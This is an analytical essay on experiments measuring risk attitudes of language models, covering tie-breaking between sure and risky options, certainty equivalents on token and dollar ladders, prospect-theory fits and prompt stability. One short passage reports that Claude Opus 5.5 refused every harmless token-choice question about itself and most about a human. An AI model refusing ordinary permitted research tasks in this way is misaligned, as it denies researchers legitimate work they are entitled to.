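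The sure shares in the table show no obvious trend by model family or size. OpenAI's three models range from 43.4% to 86.0%, and the smaller of its two GPT-5 models has the higher share. The newer of Meta's two models has the higher share but follows expected value much less closely. With only one to three models from each company, a trend would be hard to establish.

### Three kinds of tie in one percentage

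The equal-EV column pools gain-only, loss-only and mixed gambles, and Marks and Vollberg do not report them separately. As Charpentier and colleagues note, diminishing sensitivity to larger amounts favours the sure option for gains but the gamble for losses, and a pooled sure share can hide both tendencies.

The stock-trading version of the task, described below, has only mixed gambles. They are built by the same rule, and 184 of the 1,350 trials are ties. At that rate, the 900 mixed trials in the main task contain about 123 ties, which leaves about 225 ties each among the gain-only and loss-only trials. A model that always takes the sure gain, always gambles to avoid the sure loss and always declines an even bet would gamble on about 39% of all ties. Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 both gambled on 38.1%. The match may be a coincidence, since gambling on 38% of each kind of tie would produce the same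 figure.

GPT-5-nano gambled on 80 ties. Even if all 80 were loss-only, it accepted the sure loss in almost two-thirds of the loss-only ties, so its lean towards certainty must extend to losses, where most people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments gambled. GPT-5.2 gambled on about 159 ties, enough to cover most of the loss-only ones. It could therefore favour the certain option for both gains and losses, or mostly take certain gains and gamble on losses. The individual choices are public, so anyone could calculate how many of the gambles were on loss-only ties.

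### One question at a time or a whole list

Marks and Vollberg also varied the presentation for GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5. In the memory condition, each prompt repeats the model's earlier questions and answers before the new question. In the joint condition, one prompt lists 45 choices and the model replies with a numbered list of letters. These are the sure shares at equal EV (in percentages), together with those from the stock-trading version:

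| Model and task | Asked singly | With memory | Listed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, gambles in pounds | 86.0 | 79.6 | 56.0 |
| Kimi K2.5, gambles in pounds | 61.9 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5-nano, stocks | 100 | 93.5 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.5, stocks | 100 | 67.4 | 100 |

GPT-5-nano gambled on 14.0% of equal-value trials when it got them one at a time and on 44.0% when it got them all in one list. Its other choices hardly changed. In the list, it still took 99.1% of the better gambles and 0.2% of the worse ones. A tie-breaking habit could easily produce this pattern. A dislike of risk is a less likely explanation, because it would have to be much weaker in the list and yet almost never make the model turn down a better gamble in either format.

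The sure share in the list is 56.0%, close to what random choice would give. A fixed preference for one letter would give a similar share, since the gamble was Option A in about half of the trials, and the published figures don't separate a letter preference from random choice. The 275 ties come from only 30 responses, each with 45 answers, so the share is less certain than the number of ties suggests. Marks and Vollberg also note that the list changes both the answer format and the context, and either could be responsible for the result.

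Kimi K2.5, by contrast, had nearly the same sure share at ties in both formats, but in the list it took only 81.9% of the better gambles, down from 94.3%, and 1.7% of the worse ones, down from 10.0%. This greater caution lowered the expected value of its choices. The change would not have shown up in an experiment with only ties.

### Buying a stock on even news

In the stock-trading version, the model decides whether to buy a stock whose price will move tomorrow because of a piece of news. The price has a 50% chance of rising by one percentage and a 50% chance of falling by another. Not buying means a change of 0%, and buying also has an expected value of zero when the possible rise equals the possible fall.

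GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 each declined all 184 of these equal-value gambles, both in the joint condition and when asked singly. On all the other trials, GPT-5-nano in both conditions and Kimi K2.5 in the joint condition bought whenever the possible rise was larger than the possible fall and never otherwise, as would a one-line program that buys if the expected value is above zero. When asked singly, Kimi K2.5 followed this rule on all but a few choices.

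In the joint prompt, the model answers 1 to buy and 0 not to buy, and these codes are never swapped, so a preference for the digit 0 at ties could alone explain that result. That preference can't explain the answers to single questions, where buying was sometimes Option A and sometimes Option B.

It is less clear why GPT-5-nano declined every tie here but gambled on 44.0% of them in the other list, because the story, the answer format and the kind of tie all changed at once. In the main task, about four-fifths of the ties are gain-only or loss-only, where neither option leaves things as they are. In the stock version, every tie is a mixed gamble and the sure option is to do nothing, so the models may have been declining to act rather than choosing certainty. That is a sensible habit for an investor, because trading usually costs money.

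The habit of taking the sure payoff was weaker in the memory condition, where the prompts contained the model's earlier ratings of how various price moves would feel but none of its earlier choices. Kimi K2.5 bought on 32.6% of ties and GPT-5-nano on 6.5%, although the ratings don't change the payoffs. Marks and Vollberg tested whether Kimi's ratings could explain its choices in this condition, but the result was inconclusive. A formula based on each run's ratings explained the choices better than one money-based formula for all runs, though not significantly so for stocks, and worse than money-based formulas fitted to each run separately. The runs may simply have settled into different habits, in which case Kimi's sure share of 67.4% is an average across them.

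### What the prospect-theory fits add

Marks and Vollberg fitted several formulas to the choices, all of the form

P(gamble) = σ(μ × (V_gamble − V_sure)),

where V is the value of an option, μ is how sharply the model responds to differences in value, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. In the risk-neutral version V is the expected value, so the formula predicts 50% at every tie. In the prospect-theory version, a gain of x is worth x^α and a loss of x is worth −λx^α. An α below 1 means diminishing sensitivity, and a λ above 1 means that losses count for more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion.

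Some form of prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine models. The fitted values of λ were close to 1, however, and the usual estimate for people is about 2.25. Marks and Vollberg explain that prospect theory fits better partly because it can capture the preference for the sure option at equal EV, even if that preference is only a tie-breaking rule. An even bet of x has the value 0.5(1 − λ)x^α, which is negative for any λ above 1. If μ is large, prospect theory predicts that the model will nearly always decline the bet, even when λ is barely above 1.

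The stock choices show this most clearly. For GPT-5-nano asked singly, the fitted λ is 1.106. The smallest ratio of rise to fall above 1 on the grid is 10 to 9, or about 1.11, so with α = 1 any λ between 1 and 1.11 implies the same choices. Marks and Vollberg therefore treat this λ as uninterpretable. The risk-neutral formula's negative log-likelihood, which measures its misfit, is 127.7. Predicting 50% on 184 ties contributes 184 × ln 2, or 127.5, of that total, so almost all of prospect theory's advantage comes from the ties.

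When GPT-5-nano gets the choices in the main task one at a time, prospect theory fits its answers better than the risk-neutral formula does. Ties, where both options have equal expected value, account for about 396 of the risk-neutral formula's 436 points of misfit. When the choices come in a list, the risk-neutral formula fits best. The model's choices between unequal options are nearly identical in both formats, so the best-fitting formula changed mainly because the model broke ties differently.

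The fits also offer some indirect evidence about the missing split between gains and losses. An α below 1 favours the sure gain but the risky loss, so a single α cannot represent a preference for the sure option in both. For GPT-5-nano, adding a single α to the risk-neutral formula hardly improved the fit (435.8 to 435.3), while allowing separate values for gains and losses improved prospect theory's fit considerably (423.9 to 352.3). This is consistent with how few gambles it took in loss-only ties. For Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.3, a single α reduced the misfit by about a third, and separate values added almost nothing. These two models may well have preferred sure gains and risky losses, including in some choices that were not ties. Only the individual choices could confirm this, because α also affects the fit to options of unequal value.

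Studies of people sometimes model a general lean towards one answer separately. *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* fits a formula with an added constant, which captures a tendency to accept bets whatever the amounts. The value formulas of Marks and Vollberg have no such constant, so a lean towards the sure option can only show up in λ and the curvature. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, describe human data in which λ was the same across conditions although people accepted the same gambles at very different rates, and they conclude that λ is not a reliable measure of loss aversion. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, uses the term "measurement phantoms" for statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological phenomena. A λ of 1.106 that depends on 184 ties would be a measurement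 phantom if anybody read it as a mild fear of losses. Refitting the public data with a constant for the sure option would show how much loss aversion remains once the formula can represent tie-breaking separately.

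## Varying the sure amount around the tie: the Rethink Priorities benchmark

Marks and Vollberg's results show that most models choose the option with the higher expected value, but not how much expected value a model would give up for certainty. Mikaelson and colleagues measure this in a benchmark from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. They keep one gamble fixed, change the sure amount in equal steps and find where the model switches from the gamble to the sure option. Seven of the nine current models in their main comparison, when choosing for themselves, switch between the last sure amount below the gamble's expected value and the expected value itself. They gamble when gambling pays more on average, and seem to take the sure option at the tie.

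### One gamble and eleven sure amounts

The gamble has a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens and otherwise pays nothing, so its expected value is 10 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues use tokens, a made-up currency that buys nothing, instead of dollars because models have learned a lot from their training texts about how people treat money. The sure amount runs from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of 1, and each model answers 50 times at each amount.

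The prompt tells the model that it is playing a choice game and must choose one option after first assessing "which option is better for YOU". The prompt sets no goal and attaches no value to a token. Unlike in Payne's symbolic problem, a model is free to prefer certainty and accept a lower expected value to get it.

Economists often show people the whole list of sure amounts at once. Mikaelson and colleagues instead put each question in its own prompt, so the model can't use the range of amounts as a guide. They also counterbalance the order of the two options.

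To find the CE, they fit a curve to the answers:

P(sure) = σ(β₀ + β₁x),

where x is the sure amount and σ is the logistic function. The CE is −β₀/β₁, the amount at which the fitted probability of taking the sure option is 50%.

### What a certainty equivalent of 9.5 means

Suppose a model gambles in all 50 runs against a sure 9 and takes the sure option in all 50 runs at 10. Any curve that rises steeply somewhere between 9 and 10 fits these answers about equally well. The fit puts the crossing at 9.5, and the 95% interval covers nearly the whole gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has this result, with a certainty equivalent of 9.50 and an interval from 9.02 to 9.98.

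Mikaelson and colleagues don't report how often models chose the sure option at each amount, so we can only infer that GPT-5.6 Sol takes it at the tie. Their fitting method supports this inference. The interval widens when a model gives mixed answers at few amounts, so a wide interval around 9.5 is a sign of very consistent answers.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the opposite case. Its CE is also 9.50, but the interval is only 9.35 to 9.65. A model that took a sure 9 in 5 of 50 runs and gambled against a sure 10 in 5 of 50 would produce roughly these figures. GLM-5.2 probably makes a few such exceptions on either side of the switch, which make the estimate of the switch point more precise.

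Counterbalancing also rules out a preference for the first option, which could have explained Payne's 399 forced choices. A model that always takes the first of two equal options would take the sure 10 in half of the runs, and its CE would be about 10. The same is true of a model that favours the letter A, if A always comes first. GPT-5.6 Sol must have taken the sure 10 in both orders. The wording could still have broken the tie, since the sure option always begins with "Receive exactly", but the model gambled when the sure amount was 9 and the wording was the same.

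Mikaelson and colleagues describe a CE of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, so their neutral point is evidently 9.5, not 10. That is right for a risk-neutral chooser who always takes the sure amount at a tie, but one who picks at random when tied has a CE of about 10. Mikaelson and colleagues call a CE of 10.02 risk-seeking, although it is almost exactly what this second chooser would have.

### The same half-step in dollars

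In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues offered bare dollar gambles with EVs of 4, 20, 100 and 200 dollars. Each gamble had two equally likely payoffs, and the standard deviation ranged from 15% to 100% of the EV. They report the CE as a position u on a scale where the lower payoff is 0, the EV is 0.5 and the higher payoff is 1.

For gambles between nothing and twice the expected value, GPT-5.6 Sol has a u of 0.475 at expected values of both $4 and $200. On a token gamble between 0 and 20, that u corresponds to a certainty equivalent of 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues call models in this range "mildly risk averse" here, but use a different name for the same behaviour elsewhere in the paper.

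The narrower gambles help show whether the discount comes from a concave utility function or from the spacing of the sure amounts. At an EV of 200 dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol's CE is 190 dollars for a gamble between 0 and 400, a discount of 5%, and about 198.70 for a gamble between 170 and 230, a discount of about 0.6%. The ratio of the discounts is about 8 to 1. With a smoothly concave utility function, the discount grows roughly with the variance, so the ratio should be at least 40 to 1. A discount caused by the spacing of the sure amounts need not follow this pattern. Mikaelson and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash switch at the first amount below the EV on every ladder.

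This counts against a curved utility function, but not against every kind of risk aversion. A chooser who treats a 50% chance as 47.5% would value the token gamble at 9.5, so they would choose the gamble over a sure 9 but take a sure 10. Smaller steps in the sure amount would distinguish this chooser from one who prefers the sure amount only when the expected values are tied. If the prize were 2,000 tokens, the first chooser would take a sure 960, but the second would gamble unless the sure amount was at least 1,000.

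### Choosing for itself, for a human and for another AI

In what they call the token sandbox, Mikaelson and colleagues kept the one-token steps and the EV of 10 but changed who receives the tokens. The model chooses for itself, for a human or for another AI, and in the last two cases it has to estimate what the recipient would prefer. These are the CEs in tokens:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
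|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

The four models at the top don't reliably distinguish between recipients. GPT-5.6 Sol's CE and interval change by less than a hundredth of a token from one recipient to another.

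Claude Opus 5 does respond, and its CE of 9.10 for itself implies that it takes a sure 9 in a little under half of the runs, although the gamble pays 10 on average. When it chooses for a human, its CE falls to 7.98, so it probably takes a sure 9 nearly every time and a sure 8 in about half of the runs. Kimi K3's CE falls further, from 9.60 to 7.76. Its interval for a human runs from 7.36 to 8.15, about three times as wide as Claude Opus 5's, which suggests that its choices change gradually over several amounts.

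Llama 4 Maverick's figures look similar, but its choices probably change with the recipient only at the tie. When it chooses for itself, its CE of 10.44 implies that it gambles against a sure 10 in nearly every run. At the tie, it seems to split its answers about evenly for another AI and mostly take the sure option for a human. Mikaelson and colleagues count this as 0.84 tokens of greater caution on a human's behalf. But if Llama still gambles against a sure 9 and takes a sure 11 for the human, the change doesn't reduce the human's expected tokens.

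In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, Llama 4 Maverick chose the sure payoff in 89.2% of ties, the highest share of any model. Here it prefers the gamble at a tie, as long as the tokens are its own. Llama 4 Maverick therefore has no fixed way of breaking ties, but the two experiments differ in currency, wording and amounts, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

A low certainty equivalent (CE) on behalf of a human is also ambiguous, because the prompt asks the model to estimate that person's preferences. Most people are risk-averse, so a model that predicted their choices well would choose cautiously for them even if it were not risk-averse itself. Claude Opus 5's CE was 9.10 for itself and 7.98 for a human. The difference could reflect a forecast about people, though the 9.10 itself could not.

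Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, is missing from the table because it refused too often. It refused every question about tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no use, and 69% of the questions about a human's tokens. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 refused none.

### Paying for certainty

Taking a sure 10 over this gamble gives up nothing on average, while taking a sure 9 gives up 1 token and a sure 8 gives up 2. A model that uses safety only to break ties would never accept such a loss, so a certainty equivalent (CE) clearly below 9.5 is evidence of risk aversion, whereas choosing the sure amount at the tie is not. When the gamble is better by 1 token on average, Claude Opus 5 still chooses the sure amount for a human, but GPT-5.6 Sol chooses the gamble.

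The ladder also exposes models that don't respond to the amounts. Qwen3-8B, a small model, switches cleanly at 9.5 in the token sandbox. But on the bare dollar gambles between nothing and twice the EV, it took the sure option at every step. Going by the formula for u, the sure amount at the bottom step is no better than the gamble's worst outcome, so no sensible dislike of risk would explain that choice. Mikaelson and colleagues exclude such results because they suggest that the model failed to carry out the task. In an experiment with only ties, Qwen3-8B would have had a sure share of 100%, which would not have looked unusual.

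Aversion in this sense need not be an attitude to risk itself. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a low CE may only reflect diminishing marginal utility, where each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, as it is for the square-root chooser. This caveat applies less to tokens that buy nothing, since there is no obvious reason why the second ten should be worth less than the first ten, but a model may treat them like money anyway.

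Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were more cautious with dollars than with tokens in otherwise identical gambles, which is some evidence that money affects their choices. The currency did not matter for six other models, including both Claude models.

### When the tokens have consequences

Mikaelson and colleagues then gave the tokens a use. In one version, the final number of tokens determines how many extra GPU cores (processors for running AI models) the AI recipient gets. In another, it determines how strongly developers steer the recipient's future answers towards helpful and aligned behaviour. When the recipient is human, each token is worth 10 dollars.

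Of 42 comparisons with usable data, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were towards the sure option. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent (CE) for itself fell by 0.51 tokens when the tokens determined GPU cores and by 1.06 when they determined steering. Claude Sonnet 5's CE for itself did not change reliably, but its CE for another AI fell by 0.22 and 0.31 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's CE did not change in any version.

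Diminishing marginal utility explains the general shift at least as well as a dislike of risk that appears once something is at stake. The prompts link more tokens to more cores but give no exchange rate, so a model could assume that the first few extra cores help most. For steering, it isn't even obvious that a model should aim for the maximum. With money, the exchange rate is fixed, and the results were mixed. Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious for a human by 0.67 tokens, Claude Opus 5 showed no reliable change, and Kimi K3 moved 0.39 tokens towards the gamble.

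### Newer and larger models

Mikaelson and colleagues compared fifteen OpenAI models on the token ladder. Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent (CE) of 7.57, GPT-5.1 had 9.29 and GPT-5.6 had 9.49. GPT-4.1 would therefore usually take a sure 8 over a gamble worth 10 on average, while GPT-5.6 would turn down even a sure 9.

Testing only the tie would have hidden this trend. With these CEs, all three models should take a sure 10 in most runs, so the newest model would look about as cautious as GPT-4.1, whose CE was 2 tokens below the gamble's expected value.

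The smaller models in OpenAI's mini and nano lines don't show the same steady trend, and size doesn't seem decisive elsewhere either. Qwen3-8B, for example, has the same CE for itself as GPT-5.6 Sol. But halving 20 is easy, and a small model that handles this gamble may not handle harder ones, as Qwen3-8B's answers about dollars suggest.

Results from other companies' models only partly support the trend. Mikaelson and colleagues ran an older and a newer model from each of seven families on the bare dollar gambles. The newer Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models stayed close to risk-neutral whatever the size and spread of the gamble, but their predecessors did not. Llama 4 Maverick was more cautious than Llama 3.3, and GLM-5.2 was more cautious than GLM-4.6. GLM-5.2 was the most cautious model with usable results. Its certainty equivalent was about $2.75 for a coin flip between $0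 and $8, and about $65 for one between $0 and $400.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with GLM-5.2's certainty equivalent of 9.50 for its own tokens. The model treated dollars and tokens alike on the larger bare gambles, so the unit does not explain the difference. Something else in the prompt, or the size of the gamble, must strongly affect its choices.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models look more neutral because they increasingly decide by calculating expected values and choosing the option with the higher one. To test this, they had two other language models classify the written reasoning in more than 13,000 answers that went against expected value, mostly from stories about realistic decisions. The older models had usually done the calculation too. All of them except GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and it was seldom wrong.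 But the older models chose against expected value because of something in the story more often than the newer models did.

Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not show what determined its answer. If their interpretation is right, though, the trend reflects how closely models follow a calculation they could already do. That calculation favors neither option at a tie, and they left ties out of this analysis. A model could therefore follow expected value more and more strictly and still take the sure option every time the two values are equal.

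### From ten dollars to ten million

The token gamble is small, and a model that is neutral on it may not be neutral with larger sums. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with gambles whose EVs ranged from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble has an even chance of paying 0.5 or 1.5 times its EV, so the smallest pays $5 or $15. They compared each gamble with 41 sure amounts, from the lower payoff to the higher in steps of 2.5% of the EV, and collected 50 answers at each amount.

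These are the approximate discounts at both ends of the range, as a percentage of the EV, with the CE at the highest stakes:

| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million | CE at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 24 | $7.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 15 | $8.5 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 15 | $8.5 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 8 | $9.2 million |

On this ladder, a chooser who follows expected value and breaks ties towards certainty has a discount of half a step, or 1.25%. The discounts at 10 million dollars are far larger, so tie-breaking can't explain them. Bad arithmetic can't explain them either, because the prompt includes the gamble's expected value. Claude Sonnet 5 would usually accept a sure 8 million dollars over a gamble with an expected value of 10 million.

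Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick did not grow more cautious, and their CEs stayed within 4% of the EV at every level. Mikaelson and colleagues are uncertain why. The result is surprising because both models were very cautious with the bare dollar gambles. At an EV of $200, Llama 4 Maverick's CE for the widest of those gambles was about $123.

The reason may be that the prompt states the expected value, so a model only has to compare two numbers and pick the larger. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick may do just that, while the four frontier models may also consider what the money would mean to a person. Rerunning the experiment without the sentence that states the expected value would test this explanation.

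The marginal-utility caveat matters most here. With logarithmic utility, the discount grows with the stakes only if the chooser has other wealth. Without any, it is 13% at every level, but for someone who already has 5 million dollars it is practically zero at 10 dollars and about 9% at 10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's discounts at the two ends of the range are very close to that wealthy chooser's, and many people would consider such caution prudent. The discounts of 5% and 10% at the lowest stakes don't fit this explanation. By Rabin's argument, the declining value of wealth gives nobody with ordinary savings a reason to pay 50 cents or a dollar to avoid a coin flip between 5 and 15 dollars.

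Mikaelson and colleagues suggest two other explanations for the growing caution. The models may reproduce human habits from their training data, or companies may have trained them to be more careful when more is at stake. The human evidence doesn't straightforwardly support the first explanation. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) raised the payoffs in a list of lottery choices by factors of 20, 50 and 90. People became sharply more risk-averse when they were paid in cash, but the increase made little difference when the payoffs were hypothetical. The models' payoffs were also hypothetical, but the models became more cautious as the stakes rose, like the people who were paid in cash.

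However, the models' stakes rose by a factor of a million, compared with a factor of 90 in Holt and Laury's study. If Claude Opus 5's discount grows evenly with each tenfold increase, a 90-fold increase would add only about 3 percentage points, and Holt and Laury might well have missed a change of that size in their hypothetical choices.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most instructive case for predicting a model's choices. It switched cleanly at 9.5 tokens for every recipient and every consequence, and it was neutral at 10 dollars. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that even results this stable don't establish that a model maximises expected value in general, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 8% discount at 10 million dollars supports their warning.

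## The same gamble reworded and reordered

The certainty equivalents for the token gamble come from one way of asking the question, and asking it differently might have given different results. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by giving four current models dozens of variants of the same gamble. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6 hardly changed under any of them. Claude Opus 5's moved by almost 1 token when the two options swapped places, and by about 1.5 tokens when all the sure amounts appeared in one prompt.

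### Six kinds of variation

The gamble and the sure amounts stay the same in every variant. Four of the six variations also keep the wording of the options. One changes whether the model answers with a letter, in free text or in JSON. Another changes whether the sure option comes first or second. A third presents the eleven sure amounts in separate prompts or together in one. The fourth asks the model either to reason in writing before it answers or to give only the answer.

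The other two variations change the text. One rewrites the prompt, which is supposed to change only its form. For example, one rewrite replaces "Receive exactly 10 Tokens" with "100% chance of receiving 10 Tokens", and others imitate a game show host or a drill sergeant. The last variation keeps the original prompt and adds a sentence that should make no difference, such as "My financial advisor will review your answer."

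Mikaelson and colleagues count 37 rewrites, but their appendix describes only 30 besides the original prompt. They probably got 37 by adding up the settings of the four features they varied (5 + 5 + 8 + 19), which counts the original four times and includes three combinations they didn't run. Their count of 31 added sentences also includes the prompt with nothing added.

Some of these changes could reasonably affect a choice. Two of the rewrites give the model the goal of maximising its tokens, so a cautious model that then starts to follow expected value is obeying an instruction. One of the added sentences makes the tokens convertible into computing credits. No variant describes the payoffs as losses, the kind of rewording that shifted the choices of Tversky and Kahneman's students by 50 percentage points. Each variant also changes only one thing, so the tests cannot detect effects that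 appear only when changes are combined, such as a new order with a new tone.

Mikaelson and colleagues measure stability in two ways, both in tokens, with larger numbers meaning less stability. Sampling stability is the standard deviation of the CE over repeats of the same prompt. They estimate it by simulating 2,000 sets of answers from the observed rates, fitting a curve to each set, and multiplying the standard deviation of the resulting CEs by √n, where n is the number of repeats. Perturbation stability is the difference between the highest and lowest CE across the variants of one kind. For the rewrites and the added sentences, they take this difference over the 80% of variants whose CEs lie closest together.

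### Three steady models and one that moves

These results are for the four current models, in tokens. They don't cover prompted reasoning, because reasoning can't be turned off in several of the models.

| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0 | 0.022 |
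| Rewrites (80%) | 0.860 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Added sentences (80%) | 0.907 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Nothing (repeats of one prompt) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

Mikaelson and colleagues' table shows that Claude Opus 5 is less stable than the other three models, although their discussion calls it "substantially more stable". The wording is probably a slip, since they go on to describe the other three models' instability as near zero.

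Chance explains little of the variation in Claude Opus 5's CE across the rewrites. Its CE of 9.10 has a 95% interval from 8.96 to 9.20. About 25 estimates of that precision would typically span a quarter of a token, but the estimates across the rewrites span 0.86. The added sentences changed its CE about as much as the rewrites did. Some of those sentences hint at one of the options ("Most people choose the certain amount in questions like this") and others are deliberately irrelevant ("It is a Tuesday"). Mikaelson and colleagues don't report the two kinds separately, so the published figure could reflect a response to other people's choices or a more puzzling response to the day of the week.

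Claude Opus 5's CE differs by 0.95 tokens between the two orders and is 9.10 across both. If the two CEs lie evenly around 9.10, they are about 8.6 and 9.6, so Claude Opus 5 would usually take a sure 10 in both orders but a sure 9 in only one. The order would then affect whether it gives up a token of expected value for certainty, rather than how it breaks a tie. A model that followed expected value and took the first option at a tie would show a similar difference of 1 token, switching at 9.5 tokens when the sure option comes first and at 10.5 when the gamble does, but its CE across both orders would be about 10.

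The other three models have zeros under option order, so they weren't following a rule such as "take the first option when the values are equal". They also have zeros for joint presentation, meaning they switched at the same amount whether or not the choices came in a list. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, by contrast, GPT-5-nano gambled on ties far more often when they came in a list.

The words "Receive exactly" probably did not break the tie for GPT-5.6 Sol. One rewrite drops them, and the table shows zero change in the model's CE across the rewrites. The explanation remains possible because that zero covers only 80% of the variants, so about six wordings could have shifted the model's answers without affecting it.

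### Calculation as the source of stability

Mikaelson and colleagues also ran their fifteen OpenAI models through the four variations that leave the text alone. Newer generations generally moved less than older ones, and large models moved less than small ones. Mikaelson and colleagues cannot explain a few exceptions around GPT-5.4, but they suspect that the newer models' growing reliance on expected value explains both this stability and their more neutral CEs, since a computation, unlike a judgment, doesn't depend on how the question is presented.

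The older models' answers support this. These models were closer to risk neutrality when all the sure amounts appeared together than when each had its own prompt, and closer when they reasoned in writing than when they gave only an answer. Both conditions make it easier to calculate and compare expected values. If the models' caution were only a fixed preference for the sure payoff, writing out their reasoning should not have reduced it.

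At an exact tie, however, expected value doesn't determine the choice, so a model that chooses consistently there needs another rule. If a model follows expected value at the other ten sure amounts, a rewording that reversed its choice at the tie would move its CE by a full token. The largest movement in the table for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 is 0.185 tokens.

These three models seem to have a second rule that is nearly as stable as the first. It could be as simple as "gamble only if the gamble is worth more", which would make them choose the sure amount in every tie, in any order and almost any wording. The opposite rule, "take the sure amount only if it is worth more", would maximise expected value just as well but make them gamble in every tie. Llama 4 Maverick came close to this opposite rule when it chose for itself. The expected-value explanation accounts for the stability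 of either rule, but not for why most current models use the one that favours the sure amount. A slight dislike of risk would explain that, and so would a convention that the models picked up in training.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) casts some doubt on a general link between better models and risk neutrality. It reports that models with similar scores on reasoning and knowledge tests differ systematically in their risk attitudes across three tasks, and it calls capability and risk attitude "empirically orthogonal". These differences show that capability doesn't determine risk attitude, but the two could still be related. A trend within OpenAI's models could exist alongside large differences between companies. Claude Opus 5 is a capable recent model, yet it is neither risk-neutral nor stable on the token gamble.

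Another test by Mikaelson and colleagues suggests that a model's choices can be stable when a gamble is reworded without following expected value. They built three scenarios in which the low outcome triggers a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, and three in which it is only a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. The models were about equally far from expected value in both groups. Without a stated disaster, rewording moved the switch point by 0.15 to 0.24 of the distance between the gamble's two payoffs, which would be 3 to 4.8 tokens in the token gamble. With a stated disaster, it moved the switch point by only 0.01 to 0.06 of that distance.

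Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the prompt lets it settle on any single rule, such as "never risk the bridge" or "take the higher expected value". When the prompt doesn't make clear what matters, the model has to decide anew each time. For some scenarios, most of the change in answers came from adding one sentence that told the model to maximise the quantity in question. That sentence supplies the missing information, so it is hard to fault a model for changing its answer.

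### Crops, pensions and autonomy

Putting the gamble into a story is a stronger kind of rewording. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote thirteen such stories. Six are about human affairs, such as a medical treatment, a pension fund or a subway extension. In the agricultural story, for example, one crop yields either 7 tonnes or 1 tonne per hectare with equal probability, and the other reliably yields 4. In the other seven stories, the model plays an AI system that stands to gain or lose something of its own, such as computing speed, energy, users or autonomy.

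All thirteen prompts in the appendix are exact ties in their stated units, like this one. But the sure amount varies from run to run, as it does on the token ladder, and Mikaelson and colleagues don't report the tied runs separately. The vignettes mainly test whether a story can outweigh a difference in expected value, while Payne's stories offered only ties.

The two funds in the pension story have the same average rate of return but different average final sums, so whether they tie depends on which measure the model uses. The safe fund returns 7% a year for ten years, and the other returns either 12% or 2% a year throughout. One dollar grows to about $1.97 in the safe fund and to $3.11 or $1.22 in the other, an average of $2.16. The safe fund would have to return about 8% a year to match that. Mikaelson and colleagues found 82 answers, 74 of them about the pension fund, that used a quantity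 such as final wealth instead of the plain average. Most of these answers came from newer models.

To isolate the effect of the story, they subtracted the point at which each model would switch on a bare gamble of the same size and spread. They ran the thirteen vignettes and eight versions of the token gamble on an older and a newer model from each of seven families. The context shifted Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices in 13 of these 21 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's in 11, GPT-4o's in 10 and DeepSeek V3's in 5. The newer models from these four families answered almost as if they had seen only the numbers, and the context affected their choices only in the pension story.

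Claude Opus 5 is the main exception among current models. It was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen vignettes, with a CE more than 20% below the expected value. It was more cautious in nine of the vignettes than on bare gambles, and less cautious in none. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, was cautious on bare dollar gambles but nearly risk-neutral in the vignettes. In its written reasoning on the bare gambles, it treats the chooser's attitude to risk as unspecified and assumes a default, which is sometimes cautious. A vignette that names the decision maker and the purpose makes this default unnecessary.

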